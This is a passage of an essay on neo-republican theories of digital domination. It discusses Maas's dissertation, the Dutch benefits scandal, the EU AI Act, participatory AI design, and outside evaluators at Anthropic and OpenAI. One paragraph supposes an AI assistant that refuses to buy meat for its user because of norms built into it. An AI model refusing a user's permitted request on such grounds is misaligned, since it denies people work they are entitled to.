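The last chapter of the dissertation, also called "Making Sense of Digital Domination", takes up a puzzle from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke. Most neo-republicans would say that a mugger who holds someone at gunpoint dominates his victim, but Gädeke doubts it. If the mere ability to interfere is enough, it is unclear whether the domination begins when he draws the gun or when he walks into the park, and whether he dominates only his victim or everybody there. She concludes that he dominates only if social structures let him get away with it. In a sexist society where the police help men but ignore women, he dominates a woman he robs but merely takes an opportunity when he robs a man.

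Gädeke also distinguishes *interpersonal* domination, in which a particular person can interfere with someone, from *systemic* domination, in which social structures leave someone exposed even when no such person is present. A woman in the sexist society suffers systemic domination all the time, and interpersonal domination when she meets the mugger.

Maas raises the same questions about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. One of its systems flagged applications that seemed risky, and it was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality. Officials made the decisions, but Maas imagines, to keep the argument simple, that the system allocated benefits automatically. Maas, who is Dutch and has no children, asks whether the system already dominates her because she might have children one day, and whether it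 would dominate her if she applied, even though it mostly harmed immigrants. She compares three accounts of domination.

| Account | Who suffers domination? | By whom? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Anyone subject to the system, and perhaps anyone who might be | Those who control the system | Unclear |
| Marginalized | Members of oppressed groups | Their oppressors | Always systemically; interpersonally when subject to the system |
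| Socio-economic | Everyone in a digital society | Potential successful innovators | Always systemically; interpersonally when subject to a new, poorly regulated technology |

Maas finds the interactional account too vague. If someone counts as dominated because they might someday apply, the account covers too much, but if domination starts only when the system is used on them, she thinks the account reduces domination to actual interference. The marginalized account is clearer, but on that view the software only worsens an old injustice, so the domination is not specifically digital. It also leaves out people who belong to no oppressed group. Maas mentions the teachers and scriptwriters whose work changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

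Maas chooses the socio-economic account, which traces digital domination to the freedom that market societies give innovators. In the United States especially, people who object to an innovation must usually prove that it is illegal or unreasonably dangerous. They can rarely do so with a new technology, because nobody knows its effects yet and the law has not caught up, so the innovator decides and everyone else has to adapt. To identify who dominates, Maas suggests looking at the 2023 open letter that asked "AI labs" to pause AI development. People who can only ask a company to stop are in much the same position as a wife who must ask her husband for permission to go out.

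Maas began her doctorate in 2020 thinking that the problem was AI's technical limits, but two events changed her mind. After ChatGPT's release, schools hastily adopted countermeasures, including detection tools that wrongly flagged students for plagiarism. Elon Musk also refused to switch on his Starlink satellites for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces, which showed her that a country at war could depend on one man's wishes. She admits that the Starlink case has little to do with AI, but both cases persuaded her that the problem was innovation beyond public control.

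The socio-economic account fits her own examples badly. Maas says it would be incorrect to speak of domination in healthcare because innovation there is well regulated, yet healthcare is one of her dissertation's core sectors. The Dutch tax authority also fits badly, because it was a public body bound by statute and answerable to courts. Those rules gave the parents very little protection, and for years the courts upheld the authority's harsh demands for repayment. The explanation in her 2024 conference paper, "various legal limitations", came closer to what went wrong.

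The account is also at least as broad as the one she rejects. If I am dominated now because somebody may later invent something and impose it on me, it is hard to say who my master is. The example of the kind master worked because it involved an actual master with powers he could already use.

The case itself gives a better reason to think that the benefits system threatened everyone who needed it. Maas attributes the system's bias to its training data, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality as an indicator of risk. The tax authority could have chosen family size or postal code instead. A Dutch-born parent whose payments arrived on time was therefore subject to the same power as an immigrant parent, and was lucky that officials had not used it against them.

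That is a reason to return to the interactional account, but to say that domination begins only when a person needs the benefit and has no effective way to challenge how the authority decides. A parent can be subject to the system and still receive every payment, so this doesn't reduce domination to interference, as Maas fears it would. Maas has no children, so she would not yet be in the system's power. She leaves room for this position in a footnote, where she says that readers who reject her socio-economic account may still accept the interactional one.

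### Other accounts of digital domination

Most other republicans who write about digital power look at online platforms, and they disagree about where the domination lies. According to Maas, Uğur Aytaç focuses on people as citizens, because social media affects their ability to take part in politics. In a 2023 article, Bernd Hoeksema traces the power of platforms to underlying social structures, a view close to Maas's own final one. Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* (2022) covers both platforms and core AI systems. Maas complains that Susskind moves between the two without explaining why core systems dominate.

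Hamilton argues that individuals are dominated because they cannot control the algorithms that shape what they see and think, and that political communities are dominated because they cannot control the foreign companies whose platforms host their public debates. He thinks Susskind pays too little attention to the second problem, since a national regulator has limited power over a multinational company. Hamilton also describes algorithms as dominating people, which is hard to reconcile with the point that algorithms have no will. His examples are more convincing when he names an executive, such as Musk, who agreed to censor posts on X before a Turkish election.

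James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad study gig workers, such as drivers and couriers, whom companies manage through algorithms. Gig work is the easiest case for a neo-republican because a company that can cut off a driver's income through an app has much the same power as an employer who can dismiss workers at will, and the driver knows which company it is.

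## What would make developers' power accountable

Maas takes from Pettit two ways to reduce domination: make the parties' power more equal, or bring the stronger party's power under control. She rejects the first as unrealistic because she thinks equal power would require everyone to take part in building and running AI systems, and most people have neither the technical knowledge nor the wish to do so. She therefore looks for ways to hold developers and deployers accountable.

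Maas dismisses equality rather quickly. A loan applicant can become more equal to her bank without writing software. More competing lenders would help, and a borrowers' association could bargain over terms that no single applicant can change. But these remedies would do little for a parent who needs childcare benefits, since there is only one tax authority. In the sectors that matter most to Maas, protection has to come mainly from control.

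### Control from outside

Maas holds that control must come from outside the group that has the power. A company that checks itself can stop checking or ignore what it finds, so the people its systems affect still depend on its goodwill.

Voluntary guidelines fail this test because the companies that endorse them also decide what they mean, and nobody penalises a company for ignoring them. Maas shares the common worry about "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles to look responsible and carries on as before. But even a company that sincerely kept to its principles would fail her test, because it could abandon them at will, just as a kind master could still choose to mistreat his slaves.

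Maas makes a similar complaint about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for what became the EU's AI Act. The proposal required checks on "high-risk" systems but let companies carry out most of these checks themselves. Only biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, needed a third-party check. Maas feared that "regulation washing" would follow, and pointed to Volkswagen, whose cars were found in 2015 to contain software that cheated emissions tests.

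The Volkswagen case suggests that an inspector must be free to choose the test, as well as being independent. The cars' software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Outside control existed, but it failed for years because the company knew what the test would look like.

### The AI Act and the two accounts of arbitrary power

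In their joint chapter, Maas and Van den Hoven see some promise in the Act. A medical system's accuracy gives a doctor one reason to act on its results, but they think the system also needs "deontic provenance", a traceable record of who authorised it for this role and by what right. Because the Act asks developers to keep extensive documentation, people could in theory trace a system's authority back to the European Union. But they add that critics complain that industry had too much influence on the Act and that developers can decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

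In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) object that the adopted Act also leaves consultation optional. Under recital 65, a system's provider should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", and under recital 96, deployers "could" involve stakeholders where appropriate. The companies decide when consultation is relevant or appropriate. Recitals explain a law's aims and guide its interpretation, so even firmer wording would not by itself have created a duty.

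How serious these complaints are depends on what makes power arbitrary. On Lovett's account, public rules can keep power from being arbitrary whoever wrote them, so industry's influence on the Act isn't a problem as long as the rules are binding. Letting developers decide which risks are acceptable is a more serious fault, because a company can change a limit it sets for itself. On Pettit's account, which Maas now accepts, industry's influence is also a fault, because the people affected by AI don't control rules that companies have largely shaped.

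Maas's change of view thus raises the standard for a remedy. Under her 2022 definition, an independent auditor could make a bank's power non-arbitrary by enforcing published rules. Under her 2025 definition, the applicants must also have some control over the auditor. This control may be indirect, so a regulator that answers to an elected parliament could qualify. But Maas and Moreno Inglés expect some companies to follow the Act outside Europe too, because the EU market is so large. A loan applicant in Brazil might then benefit from European rules that she cannot vote on, which Lovett could count as protection from domination but Pettit could not.

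### Participation at the developer's discretion

Maas first turned to design methods to give people affected by AI systems more direct control. In 2022 she recommended approaches such as participatory design, in which developers invite these people to comment while a system is still being built. They could then contest decisions early, and it would be easier to find where a design went wrong. She already noted that the methods were vague about whom to invite, and two years later she and Moreno Inglés made this their main objection.

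Participants remain as dependent on a developer's will as before if the developer can exclude them at any moment or choose which of their suggestions count. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare such a developer to a benevolent dictator. People the developer never invited have even less recourse. The invitation may also serve the company's image, a practice critics call "participation-washing".

Maas and Moreno Inglés judge participation by a ladder that Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969. On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens into supporting decisions already made. Higher up, officials consult citizens but need not act on what they hear. On the top rungs, citizens share decisions with the authorities, receive delegated power or take full control. Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation empowers people only on these top rungs. One sign of real power would be the ability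 to refuse a system altogether, which participants in AI design seldom have.

To give participation "teeth", they propose that the law require an independent party in the design process, trained in involving stakeholders. This party would suggest which stakeholders to invite and how many, and check that the developers took their answers into account. They do not want the law to specify which groups to include, because even hospitals in the same country differ in how they diagnose and treat patients. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

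This would stop developers from choosing whether to consult anyone, but it might not give anyone else control. The proposal leaves open who would appoint the independent party, who would rule on a contested decision and whether participants could stop a system. Maas and Moreno Inglés also suggest that the party who helps developers include people could check whether the developers did so properly, which would partly mean auditing its own work. Unless someone can overrule the developers, the proposal amounts to well-documented consultation, which is only midway up Arnstein's ladder.

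### Whether participation is worth its cost

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in AI. He argues that such participation uses resources in a way that leads to injustices, overlaps with existing forms of governance and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He also thinks the case for it is weak. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct this argument, participation is worth its drawbacks when it legitimises something that coerces people, pervasively affects their lives or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI adds anything of this kind. In his view, AI coerces people only in sectors that already did so, such as the courts, and the pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures.

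Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people by forcing them to be subject to it. Medicine, finance and the courts have come to rely on AI, and nobody can function normally in a modern society without these institutions. They grant that individual applications may not create new coercion, but think that AI does so across society as a whole. They also want to involve representative groups instead of everybody, which would be less burdensome.

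Their reply doesn't fully answer the objection. People couldn't opt out of the courts before AI either, so this shows that courts need legitimacy, which Himmelreich can accept. A better reply is that AI can change who coerces people even if it doesn't add to the coercion. When a court buys software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, some of the judge's influence passes to the vendor's managers, whom voters didn't elect and higher courts don't supervise.

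*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) offers support for this reply. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the norms built into it, the people who chose those norms are indirectly coercing its user. But the paper also requires anyone who defends democratic control on this basis to show that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent the wrong equally well.

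Maas and Moreno Inglés do not discuss the comparison with experts, but a neo-republican could answer that experts resemble the kind master when they decide wisely for people who cannot remove or overrule them. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, likewise prefer a justification based on relations between people to one based only on good outcomes. However, the neo-republican answer will persuade only those who already side with Pettit against Lovett.

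The objection about cost is easier to answer. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends scaling participation to a system's risk and comparing the cost of participation with that of harmful deployments, including repairing the damage. Consulting parents before the Dutch tax authority deployed its risk-scoring system would surely have been cheaper than compensating thousands of them afterwards. Participants would not need to be engineers, because they could decide a system's objectives and acceptable risks and leave the technical settings to experts.

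Himmelreich's own proposal, to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, is closer to Maas's position than their dispute suggests. A regulator that answers to parliament and has authority over software vendors would fit both his proposal and Pettit's idea of indirect control. Maas could accept such a regulator without giving up her theory, but she would have to admit that the people affected by software need not take part in designing it.

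Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, also draws on the republican tradition but asks more of citizens than Maas does. He wants citizens and users not only to take part in deliberation but also to help ensure, "creatively and communicatively", that AI contributes to the common good. Maas cares whether people *could* correct the powerful, as the rider could her horse. Coeckelbergh's more active users wouldn't necessarily have that control, since a company could still withdraw a product they were using inventively.

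### Who should own AI

Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that better consultation would be enough while a few corporations own the data and computing power that AI depends on. They borrow Marx's concepts of the relations of production (how people are organised to produce things) and the means of production (the assets they need to do so). Large technology companies accounted for about two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Maas later took a related view, that digital domination comes from the freedom market societies give innovators.

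They mention several alternatives without committing to one. Trebor Scholz advocates platform cooperatives, owned by workers or a wider group of stakeholders. James Muldoon's "platform socialism" would place digital assets under local, regional, national or global ownership, at the smallest workable level. Others hope to run cooperatives through decentralised autonomous organisations, which use blockchain software for voting and record-keeping.

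Spreading ownership makes power more equal, so these proposals revive the remedy that Maas rejected in 2022. Her original reason for calling equality unrealistic does not apply to them, because shared ownership does not require everyone to become a programmer. But a change of owner helps the people a system affects only if they are among the new owners. A cooperative of programmers could treat loan applicants the same way shareholders do, whereas a credit union that belongs to its borrowers gives them a vote. Public ownership does not guarantee better treatment either, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.

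### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading AI companies let in outside evaluators. Maas's dissertation predates these arrangements, so the following application of her test is not hers.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. All four organisations are outside the companies they examine, so the arrangements improve on the internal checks that Maas criticised.

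The companies chose their evaluators, however. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners inside large banks, but regulators choose those examiners. Anthropic also wrote the sensible rule that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not act as an auditor.

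The evaluators have considerable freedom to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. As recently as June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

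Even so, redactions can remove much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

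Maas conceded in 2022 that public control might violate a company's intellectual property, and METR's report shows this conflict in practice. Letting a few outsiders see the company's secrets and publish their conclusions is a reasonable compromise. But the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that readers cannot see, so METR gains more of a check on Anthropic than the public does.

The greatest weakness of such arrangements is how easily they can end. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's lasts four months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the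 pilot, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to do anything, but thinks it falls short of the promise. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges argued that the company could revoke any authority METR had.

Both companies would damage their reputations if they shut the evaluators out, and a neo-republican can count that as a small constraint. But the evaluators can only publish their findings and cannot order a company to withdraw a system. Lovett's standard would require a law that guarantees their access, stops companies from dismissing them and gives some authority a duty to act on their reports. Pettit's would also require that authority to answer to the people whom the systems affect, who so far have had no part in choosing the evaluators or their questions.
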